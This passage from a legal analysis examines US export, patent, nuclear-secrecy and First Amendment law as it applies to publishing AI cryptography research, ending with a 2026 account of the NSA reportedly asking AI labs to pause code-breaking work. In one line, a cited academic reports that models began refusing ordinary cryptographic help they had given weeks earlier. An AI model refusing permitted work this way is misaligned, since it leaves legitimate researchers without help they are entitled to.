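To qualify for the exclusion, the developer has to do no more than email the code's web address to BIS and to a coordinator at the NSA, and since 2021 this has applied only to code that uses proprietary or unpublished cryptography. Without the exclusion, posting controlled encryption code where people abroad can download it counts as an export. The rules do not cover the same source code printed in a book. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged an earlier, much stricter version of these controls in court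 in the 1990s.

Export rules are looser for encryption code than for other technology in one respect. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines exporting such code as sending it out of the country or transferring it to a foreign embassy or affiliate. Showing the code to a foreign student on an American campus is therefore not a deemed export, although explaining the unpublished technology behind it might be.

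### Military technical data

The State Department administers separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, for military equipment and the technical data needed to design, build, operate or repair it. The rules exclude general scientific and mathematical principles that schools commonly teach. They normally don't cover a paper on training image classifiers, but they could well cover instructions for fitting a classifier to a particular missile seeker.

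The State Department also excludes fundamental research, but only at accredited American institutions of higher learning. Under the text reproduced by Stony Brook University, a university loses the exclusion if it or its researchers accept other restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the work and applies specific controls on access to the results. Company researchers cannot use this exclusion, even for basic work they intend to publish.

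Information already in the public domain is still not considered technical data. It is less clear whether someone may put military data there without first getting approval. In 2015 the State Department proposed requiring advance approval but did not adopt the change.

### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created the first export control aimed specifically at AI model weights. The control covered advanced "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. It excluded every open-weight model and any model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. It also covered some weights produced abroad with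 American chip technology.

Developers were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. That month BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. The text still stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, which left exporters unsure about the parts that repeated older guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed the control on weights on November 19, 2026, in a rule that mainly restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

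Closed weights are still subject to export law because they are items in the United States, so a company could need a license to send them to an embargoed country or a blacklisted buyer. Letting foreign customers use a model over the internet is different. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS has long not considered it an export when foreigners use software on an American server but cannot download it.

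Even while the control existed, it would not have stopped a developer from publishing weights, because it excluded open models and so restricted only private transfers.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

The patent system comes closest to routine government screening of private research. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent and Trademark Office screens applications for subjects that might affect national security and shows those it selects to the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy or another designated agency. If that agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent.

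Most patent secrecy orders cover government-backed work, but the government can also impose them on private inventors whose work it didn't fund, as it did with two cryptographers in 1978. An inventor under an order cannot present the same idea at a conference.

An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it each year if it decides the national interest still requires secrecy. There is no limit on the number of renewals. In wartime an order stays in force until a year after hostilities end. The inventor can ask the office to rescind the order and, if it refuses, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

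Anyone who knowingly and willfully breaks a secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The patent office can also treat the invention as abandoned, so the inventor loses the patent and any claim to compensation. Inventors can't avoid these rules by applying abroad, because they need a license to file a foreign application for an invention made in the United States until six months after the US filing.

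Under the act, an inventor can claim compensation for the damage that an order causes and for any government use of the invention, but only once the patent office has found that the application would otherwise have earned a patent. This is a serious obstacle for mathematicians and many machine learning researchers, because courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas. An official can impose an order on an application that would have failed, and its author may then be unable to publish or claim payment. If the agency and the inventor can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

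About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, up from about 5,100 in 2010, according to totals the Patent and Trademark Office released under the Freedom of Information Act. Most were renewals, and the office typically issued about a hundred new orders a year. It receives several hundred thousand applications annually, so ordinary inventors rarely receive an order. The totals do not show how many orders involved AI.

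The act applies only to people who apply for a patent, which leaves a very large gap because an author can post a paper without filing anything. American law also gives inventors a year after their own publication to file, and a secrecy order issued after publication would achieve little.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Only information about nuclear weapons can be secret without any official having looked at it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is restricted from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call it "born secret".

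Congress adopted this approach in 1946, when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb and wanted to keep its methods secret. Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act, so the order's requirement that the government own or control the information does not apply. Officials have maintained that even a private person's independent work can be Restricted Data. The government relied on the act when it sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb.

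The Department of Energy decides what to declassify, while the Justice Department can seek an injunction or prosecute. Someone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend that harm.

Most AI papers fall outside the Atomic Energy Act because of their subject. A new training method is not data about nuclear weapons, even if a weapons laboratory later uses it. A paper on controlling an ordinary power reactor wouldn't usually raise a problem either, since the government has declassified most information about civilian reactors. The risk arises when a model produces specific answers, such as a workable warhead dimension or an improved process for enriching uranium. A team testing whether a chatbot could design a nuclear weapon might accidentally create Restricted Data and include it in the paper's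 appendix.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, block transactions in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of the resulting sanctions. At first reading, the act seems to give the government strong power to restrict publication.

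However, the act does not let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or means of transmission. In 2020 federal judges relied on it to block the Commerce Department's restrictions on the video app TikTok, and it covers a scientific paper much more clearly than a video app.

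The exemption does not protect material subject to certain export controls or the espionage laws. OFAC has also read the exemption as covering only finished works. In 2003 it told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a large scientific publisher, that editing papers by authors in Iran required a license. The next year it reversed its position and issued a general permission for ordinary publishing work with authors in several sanctioned countries, though not with their governments. It is less clear whether a file of model weights would count as informational material.

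### A worked example: breaking a cipher with AI

The table gives the likely legal position of two hypothetical teams that find the same attack on a cipher protecting payment terminals around the world, without using any government secrets. The first is a university team that uses a commercial AI model and wants to post a paper and its code. Its professor has an NSF grant with no publication restrictions, and one of its students is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. The second team works for a company that has no government contracts and funds the work itself.

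| Law | University team | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Probably no power to classify, but the grant gives officials an argument | No power to classify |
| NSDD-189 | Protects against agency restrictions short of classification | Does not apply |
| Commerce export rules | Paper excluded while the team is free to publish | Paper excluded if the company intends to publish |
| State Department rules | Do not apply to a commercial cipher | Do not apply to a commercial cipher |
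| Invention Secrecy Act | Applies only if someone files a patent application | Applies only if someone files a patent application |
| Atomic Energy Act | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Emergency economic powers | Published paper exempt | Published paper exempt |

Using AI in the research changes few of these answers, because the laws depend on what the result is, who owns it and who receives it, not on how researchers found it.

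**The university team.** Officials can classify information about cryptology, and an attack on working payment terminals is clearly related to national security, so the limit on classifying basic research would give the professor little help. The main defense is that the government does not own or control the result. If NSF or another agency disagreed, it would have to argue that the team had produced the attack "for" the government, which is a weak argument when the professor designed the project. If the professor believed that the attack needed classifying, the order would require the team to protect it while an agency decided.

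The Chinese student can work on the attack without an export license as long as the team intends to publish and has accepted no restrictions. The team can also send its draft to reviewers in Europe. The code may count as encryption software, but it should also be outside export control if the team posts the source code publicly and sends any notice the rules require.

Two ordinary decisions could change this. The university's patent office might file an application before the conference, as these offices often do to protect foreign patent rights. Government screeners would then see the attack and could stop the talk with a secrecy order. Or the team might accept money from a payments company that wants the right to veto the paper. The professor might then need a license to discuss unpublished details with the Chinese student.

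If government officials asked the professor to leave out one crucial step, and the professor agreed to keep it secret indefinitely, that step would probably become controlled technology, though the published part of the paper would remain free of export control. The professor might then need a license to explain the step to a new Chinese student, even though the first student helped discover it. A short delay while the terminals' manufacturers fixed the weakness should be safer, because the team would still intend to publish everything.

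Officials have an even weaker case for classifying the company's result, since no federal money paid for it. NSDD-189 does not protect the company, but the company has little need for it, because the policy limits the conditions agencies attach to their funding.

If a company intends to publish an attack, its researchers can share the work with foreign colleagues as fundamental research. If it decides to keep the attack as a trade secret, the unpublished technology becomes subject to export rules, and sharing it with a Chinese engineer on the staff may count as a deemed export. A standing license exception for encryption items lets American companies share much of this material with foreign employees for internal work, though not with citizens of some embargoed countries.

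The company could post the whole paper on its website without an export license or a license exception, but warning a terminal manufacturer in China privately could be more difficult. If the company never published the details, sending them to the manufacturer would be an export of unpublished technology, so its lawyers would have to look for a license or an exception.

A company is unlikely to patent an attack it can't sell, so it would probably never be subject to a secrecy order. If the company chose to publish at once, officials who wanted a delay would have to persuade it to wait or ask a court to stop it.

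## How far the First Amendment lets the government block a paper

The First Amendment says that Congress shall make no law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and courts also apply it to federal agencies. Courts are most hostile to prior restraint, a government act that stops speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. A court order blocking a paper's publication is a prior restraint, and so is a rule that makes authors get a license before they publish.

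Part of the reason is practical. An author prosecuted after publishing can argue that the law is unconstitutional, and by then the public has read the paper. But an author who defies a court order not to publish usually can't defend themselves by arguing that the order was unconstitutional, even if a higher court later finds that the judge should never have issued it.

An author's First Amendment protection depends largely on their dealings with the government. Officials can rarely stop someone with no obligations to the government from publishing. They have far more power over people who signed a secrecy agreement, and somewhat more over people whose research the government funds. If officials only ask an author or a company to withhold work, a court has to decide whether the request was really a threat.

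### Authors with no tie to the government

The modern law begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state statute let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper that had accused the police chief and other officials of tolerating gangsters. To escape the ban, the publisher had to convince a judge that the charges were true and printed with good motives. Chief Justice Hughes called this "the essence of censorship", and the Court struck down the statute by five votes to four.

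Hughes added that in wartime the government could still stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or "the number and location of troops". The case did not involve any such secret, but government lawyers have relied on the remark ever since. It fits scientific research poorly, because a sailing date is a single fact that is useful to an enemy for only a few days, while a new method stays useful to both attackers and defenders for years.

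Forty years later the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1971) refused by six votes to three. In a brief joint opinion, the Court said that any system of prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome it.

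The joint opinion does not explain what would justify blocking publication, so later courts have had to rely on the justices' separate opinions. Justices Black and Douglas would not have allowed any order against the press. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a ship already at sea. He objected that the government had argued only that publication "could" or "might" do harm.

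Courts most often quote Justice Stewart's version. He was convinced that officials were right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Justice White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but both justices still voted for the newspapers. Under this approach, the government can fail to block a paper even if publishing it would cause serious harm.

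White, Stewart and Justice Marshall also stressed that Congress had passed no law authorizing such orders. Marshall noted that in 1917 Congress had refused to let the president ban the publication of defense information, and that in 1957 it had rejected a proposal to make disclosing secret documents a crime. The government needed five votes and had three, so a suitable statute might have changed the result. White warned the newspapers that they could still face prosecution after publishing.

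### The hydrogen bomb article

The government tested that opening in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor asked the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued to stop publication.

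Because Restricted Data is "born secret", the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked or formally classified the information. The lawyer James Goodale objected to this at the time in *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979).

Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction on March 26. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get there sooner. He saw a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would infringe a cherished freedom, but someone could later correct that error, while wrongly letting it publish might help bring about nuclear war.

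He gave three reasons for treating the Pentagon Papers differently. The papers covered events from three to twenty years earlier, and the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment. The most important difference, he wrote, was that a specific statute applied in this case, although he would have issued the order without one.

Warren's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Stewart's test. A country that read the article would still have needed years to build a bomb, so Warren had to count a faster start as "immediate" damage. A judge who weighs a small chance of catastrophe against a few months of lost speech will nearly always block publication. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle, told Warren that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering, and its warning would apply equally to AI.

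In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the order after learning that two government reports containing the bomb's three key concepts had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake. Warren refused in a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He held that the mistake had not put the concepts in the public domain and that other published articles only speculated about them. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports, a doubt that one would expect to help the magazine under a heavy presumption against prior restraint.

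The case ended in September, when a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb. According to UPI (1979), the Justice Department dropped its suit as moot the next day, along with a similar one against *The Daily Californian*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) reads only "dismissed". *The Progressive* printed the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

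No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so it does not bind other judges. But it shows that a judge may block a technical article, even one by an author who had no access to secrets, if the subject is frightening enough and Congress has legislated on it. A professor who finds an attack on a commercial cipher has a stronger case than Morland had, because no statute like the Atomic Energy Act covers cryptography.

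### Authors who signed a secrecy agreement

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court largely upheld an order requiring a former CIA employee to submit his writing to the agency before publishing it. Victor Marchetti had signed secrecy agreements when he joined the CIA and when he left 14 years later. The government obtained the order after he wrote a novel about an intelligence agency and began planning a nonfiction book. The judges reasoned that he had learned the agency's secrets in a position of trust and had promised to keep them.

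They also set limits that still matter. The CIA could cut only classified information that the government had not officially disclosed, and it had to answer within 30 days. If Marchetti wanted to challenge a cut in court, he had to bring the case himself. His book appeared in 1974 with blank spaces marking the agency's 168 remaining cuts. In a follow-up case, *Knopf v. Colby* (1975), the same court held that information does not enter the public domain until the government officially discloses it. Warren relied on that ruling against *The Progressive*, although neither Morland nor his editors had promised the government anything.

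The Supreme Court was harder on Frank Snepp, a CIA officer who published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Court still took away all his profits from the book and required him to submit future writing for review. It decided the case without hearing oral argument, and said in a footnote that the CIA could impose "reasonable restrictions" on its employees' speech even without an express agreement. That standard is far easier for the government to meet than Stewart's.

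Five former officials tried to narrow *Snepp* in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). They argued that the review systems at the CIA, the NSA, the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were too vague, covered too much and had no firm deadlines. The appeals court agreed that they had the right to sue but found the systems reasonable, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A former NSA mathematician who objects to a long delay therefore has little chance of overturning the system and would do better to challenge specific cuts to the paper.

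Even with a signed agreement, a court may not block a text that is already circulating. In 2020 a judge found that the former national security adviser John Bolton had probably broken his agreement but refused to stop his book because hundreds of thousands of copies had already gone out.

These cases help explain why security clearances matter so much to AI companies. One rule the NSA is reportedly considering would require clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography. People who get clearances sign nondisclosure agreements, so the rule could move researchers from the protection of the Pentagon Papers case to the much weaker protection of *Snepp*. Researchers would have a good argument that their situation is different, because Snepp chose a job that gave him access to government secrets, while a company mathematician would be signing only to keep doing mathematics that requires no secrets.

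### Authors whose research the government funds

The government may choose which activities it funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund a family planning program on the condition that clinics not discuss abortion as an option within the program. The majority said the clinics' staff remained free to speak outside the program. It also described universities as a traditional sphere of free expression, where the government's power to attach conditions to its money is more limited.

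Stanford University used that passage a few months later. The National Institutes of Health had offered Stanford a contract of about $1.5 million for research on an artificial heart device. One clause required the researchers to get a contracting officer's approval before publishing preliminary results that might mislead the public or harm the agency. Stanford refused to sign, and the agency gave the contract to another university.

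In *Board of Trustees of Leland Stanford Junior University v. Sullivan* (1991), Judge Harold Greene held the clause unconstitutional. He reasoned that the clinic staff in *Rust* could speak freely on their own time, while the heart researchers could not discuss their results anywhere. He also found the clause too vague, since almost any preliminary result might have an "adverse effect" on someone. Greene was a trial judge, so his decision does not bind other courts, and the contract did not involve national security.

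The Supreme Court later clarified the limits on funding conditions in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), when it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may set conditions that define the program it is paying for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program.

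A publication clause falls between the two. The government can argue that it is paying for private advice and that the results are part of what it bought. The researcher can answer that the clause covers every talk, conversation and later article about the findings. The Pentagon's disclosure clause has the same problem as the one in Stanford's contract, because a contracting officer may refuse approval without meeting any precise standard. The clause is easier to defend when the department has given the contractor sensitive data, since the contractor then resembles Marchetti more than the Stanford team. A university whose research uses no government information would have the best chance of winning as Stanford did.

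### Companies that officials ask to hold back

Officials can't avoid the First Amendment by making a threat and calling it advice. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors letters listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The letters thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that the commission could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the listed titles. One distributor stopped selling the books and returned its copies to the publishers.

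In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, because the distributor that complied with its notices had not done so voluntarily. The publishers won the case even though the commission had written only to distributors.

The Supreme Court applied the rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it, in part by telling executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they cut ties with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticize and persuade, but they may not threaten to use their power to punish or suppress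 speech. To tell the difference, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, shows how hard such a case can be to bring. Two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing to seek an order against the officials, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had started before much of the contact with the government. The users could not show that officials had caused particular removals or were likely to cause more.

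### The NSA's reported request

Judges would lack most of the facts they need to apply these cases to the NSA's reported request that AI companies pause cryptography research. Its wording is not public. The Reuters report describes a request, but Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls it a directive and adds that the agency's legal authority is unclear. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports the NSA's reply that it is working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies and is "not slowing down advances in technology".

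The NSA could violate the First Amendment even without formal authority over the companies, as the Rhode Island commission did. The power that the companies believe the government has over them matters more. The NSA's director already decides which AI models Executive Order 14409 covers, and the administration has reportedly made Anthropic suspend access to one. A company could reasonably take a request from such an official as a warning. But if the official only described a danger and asked for help, the request was lawful persuasion.

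Outsiders don't know whether anyone mentioned contracts, export licenses or new rules, whether a company refused, or what happened if one did. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the agency has shared proposed rules with the companies, but that Reuters could not establish whether the rules would become formal, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

The companies reportedly paused research as well as publication, which complicates the question because courts have said much less about a right to do research than about a right to publish it. The government can clearly regulate an experiment that releases a virus, but cryptography research is harder to separate from speech. Much of it consists of reasoning and calculation, and a researcher barred from doing the mathematics would have nothing to publish.

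The companies could sue most easily, but a company that agrees with the request has no reason to. Academics who lose access to AI models might have more reason to sue. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, writes that models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary cryptographic work that they would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic has barred all customers from using its models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Under *Murthy*, those academics would need evidence, such as an email, that Anthropic adopted the restriction because of government pressure, since the company has its own reasons not to help people break ciphers.

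### Code as speech

An AI paper usually comes with code, and the government can argue that code is a tool, not speech. The leading cases on this question come from the 1990s, when officials "treated encryption like a weapon" (Richman 2026, *Privacy's Defenders Podcast*).

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish it, and he sued in 1995. A trial judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm final deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

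That appeal ruling is no longer law because the court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite the ruling's reasoning, but other judges are free to ignore it.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is therefore the firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export the same code in a printed book but needed a license to post it. The federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The export rules had changed by then, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether they were valid.

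An author can lose even when the First Amendment protects the work. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed, so a weaker justification was enough. In 2016 a third court let the State Department keep files for 3D-printed guns offline while a lawsuit continued, without deciding whether the restriction was constitutional.

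On this reasoning, a paper that explains an attack has the most protection. A short, readable program that demonstrates the attack has somewhat less, and a finished tool that anyone can run has even less. Model weights may have the weakest claim, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea, although researchers do study them and a developer might publish them partly to make a point about openness. A law that restricted weights and working tools would be much easier to defend if it left papers alone.

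### The 1978 opinion and the safeguards a license would need

In 1978 President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked whether the government could lawfully use the State Department's arms export rules to license cryptographic research. Assistant Attorney General John Harmon, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, answered that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private-sector scientists and mathematicians from disclosing their own ideas. He concluded that the licensing standards were too vague and that authors had no adequate way to get a judge to review a refusal.

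Harmon thought a review system for cryptography "might" be constitutional if Congress or the agencies wrote precise standards and added procedural safeguards. His opinion does not bind courts, but agencies normally follow the office's advice. In 1984 the State Department removed a note that had told authors to get approval before publishing technical data.

The safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore theater owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because of how the system worked. Applied to research papers, its rules would require the following:

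- Reviewers must approve the paper or go to court within a short period fixed by law.
- The government, not the author, must start the court case and prove that the paper falls within the ban.
- Any restraint before the judge rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing position.
- The judge must decide quickly.

The law would also need standards clear enough for authors to know whether they had to submit a paper, and for a judge to check the reviewers' decision. None of the existing review systems for people who signed agreements would meet these requirements. Under the Pentagon's rules, a private author may wait more than 120 business days for a decision and must then be the one to file any lawsuit.

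Even a review system with perfect procedures might violate the First Amendment. Brennan, who wrote *Freedman*, said in the Pentagon Papers case that *Freedman* did not apply there. The film censors were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, so they only had to separate unprotected films from protected ones. A scientific paper is protected speech even if it is dangerous. Harmon treated *Freedman* as a guide to how the government might review cryptography, but on Brennan's view the government would first have to justify suppressing protected speech.

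### Would a narrow AI review law survive?

Suppose Congress passed a law that covered only working attacks on a published list of ciphers that banks, hospitals and the government rely on. A researcher who found such an attack would have to show it to reviewers 14 days before publishing. If the reviewers wanted a longer delay, they would have to persuade a judge that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Any order would expire after a fixed period that gave the owners of the affected systems time to repair them.

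Supporters of such a law could argue that it would supply the congressional authorization that White, Stewart and Marshall found missing in 1971, and would also limit the orders. They could add that the harm would be far more immediate than in *The Progressive*, because a country that read Morland's article still had to build a bomb, while a criminal who read a working attack on the cipher might use it the same day. An order would only delay publication by a few weeks, and the author could still warn the public in the meantime that the cipher was unsafe.

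They could add that the Supreme Court often defers to the government on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful methods. A judge who accepted Warren's "disparity of risk" would find it easy to approve a 14-day delay.

Opponents would answer that the law silences authors before anyone has shown that their papers are dangerous. In 1971 and 1979 the government went to court over specific texts that its officials had read. Under this law, every author in the category would have to wait, including those whose attacks turned out to be harmless. Brennan thought that even delaying the newspapers for a few days while judges studied the case had violated the First Amendment. *Holder* is a weak answer to this objection because the ban in that case applied only to work done for or with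 the listed groups and left people free to speak independently.

The category would also be hard to keep narrow. Authors would have to guess whether a partial result counted as a "working attack", and cautious ones would submit theory papers for review to be safe. If the law applied only to attacks found with AI, it would cover nearly all new research but not equally dangerous attacks found by hand. If it applied to every method, it would be the general licensing of cryptography that Harmon warned against.

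The public's interest is also stronger here. Warren saw no plausible reason why citizens needed the technical details of a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. But people who rely on a broken cipher need to know that it is broken, and their engineers may need the details to judge which systems are at risk and whether a proposed repair works. The government would also have to explain why it could not rely on milder methods, such as asking authors to wait or helping companies replace the cipher sooner. If a foreign team posted the same attack during the 14 days, the law would restrain only Americans.

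The opponents probably have the better case against a general duty to submit. The government's chances would improve if Congress instead let it seek orders only against particular papers that officials had already read and could show to be dangerous. But such a power would often be useless because, as White observed in 1971, publication normally happens before the government can stop it. Officials had time to sue *The Progressive* only because its editor had mailed them the article.

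## The NSA and AI cryptography research in 2026

In 2026, AI companies testing unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the ciphers that protect the internet. The companies told officials before publishing the findings. The NSA reportedly asked them to pause the research, but neither side went to court.

Banks, hospitals and governments use ciphers to keep messages secret and to prove that a payment or a software update is genuine. Anyone who breaks a widely used cipher could read those messages or forge those proofs on every system that relies on it.

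Official statements confirm the findings and the decision to withhold the details. Accounts of private talks, pauses and possible new rules come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies and the administration begin private talks | Unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic pauses cryptography research | One unnamed source |
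| November | Google does the same | Two unnamed sources |
| By late November | OpenAI does the same | Unnamed sources |
| December 2 | The NSA warns of new discoveries | Published notice |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | Published statement |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is weighing three rules | Two unnamed sources |
| December 8 | The NSA denies slowing down technology | Statement to reporters |
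| December 8 | Anthropic bans customers from developing new attacks with its models | Published policy |

### Private talks and pauses

The talks began in the summer, according to VandeHei, who named no sources. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected in the mathematics behind code-breaking. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but they had not done so.

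Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, posted on July 28, 2026, describes two attacks that did not affect any system in use. The company showed the research to the government before publishing it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

The companies' reports alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did, but two sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). One source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Google's research came to a near standstill in November. The sources gave no month for OpenAI, but the news site The Information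 had reported on November 30 that the company had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs.

The *Financial Times* described a somewhat different request on December 4. According to a timeline by the cryptographer Grubbs, the newspaper reported that the NSA had asked the companies to pause their investigations and limit any further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. Some research could then continue, but the NSA would know about it from the start and would have less need to review a finished paper.

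At least five news outlets have reported a pause or a request for one, so something of the kind probably happened. But the reports may not be independent, because the same few people could have spoken to several reporters. None of the companies has publicly described what it stopped doing.

VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. This would explain why they asked for a pause in research and not just in publication, since a spy with access to a company's computers could copy an unpublished attack.

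### The December 2 warning

The public first heard from the government on December 2, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, in a notice quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). National security systems are the networks that carry classified information or directly support military and intelligence work. Post-quantum cryptography uses newer ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers.

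The notice said that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some systems in current use, but it did not name the systems or the companies. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) adds that the agency wanted operators to make their systems' ciphers easy to change, ahead of a January 1 deadline in its own standards. VandeHei reported that the NSA issued the warning sooner than the companies had expected.

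In its notice, the NSA called the danger "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the White House, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

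They are probably compatible. The NSA was considering the new discoveries together with the older worry about quantum computers, and it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore at risk today, even if nobody can read it until 2030. The risk to someone shopping online is much lower.

British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in current use, but they too saw no immediate threat. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, urged organizations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible.

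Some companies knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said it had received a briefing but could not share all the details. Tsai quotes Prince's advice to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two families of ciphers that protect much of the internet. On December 7 *The New York Times* identified elliptic curves as an area of concern, according to Grubbs. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve signatures to authorize payments, fell sharply in price after the warning.

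### The companies' statement of December 5

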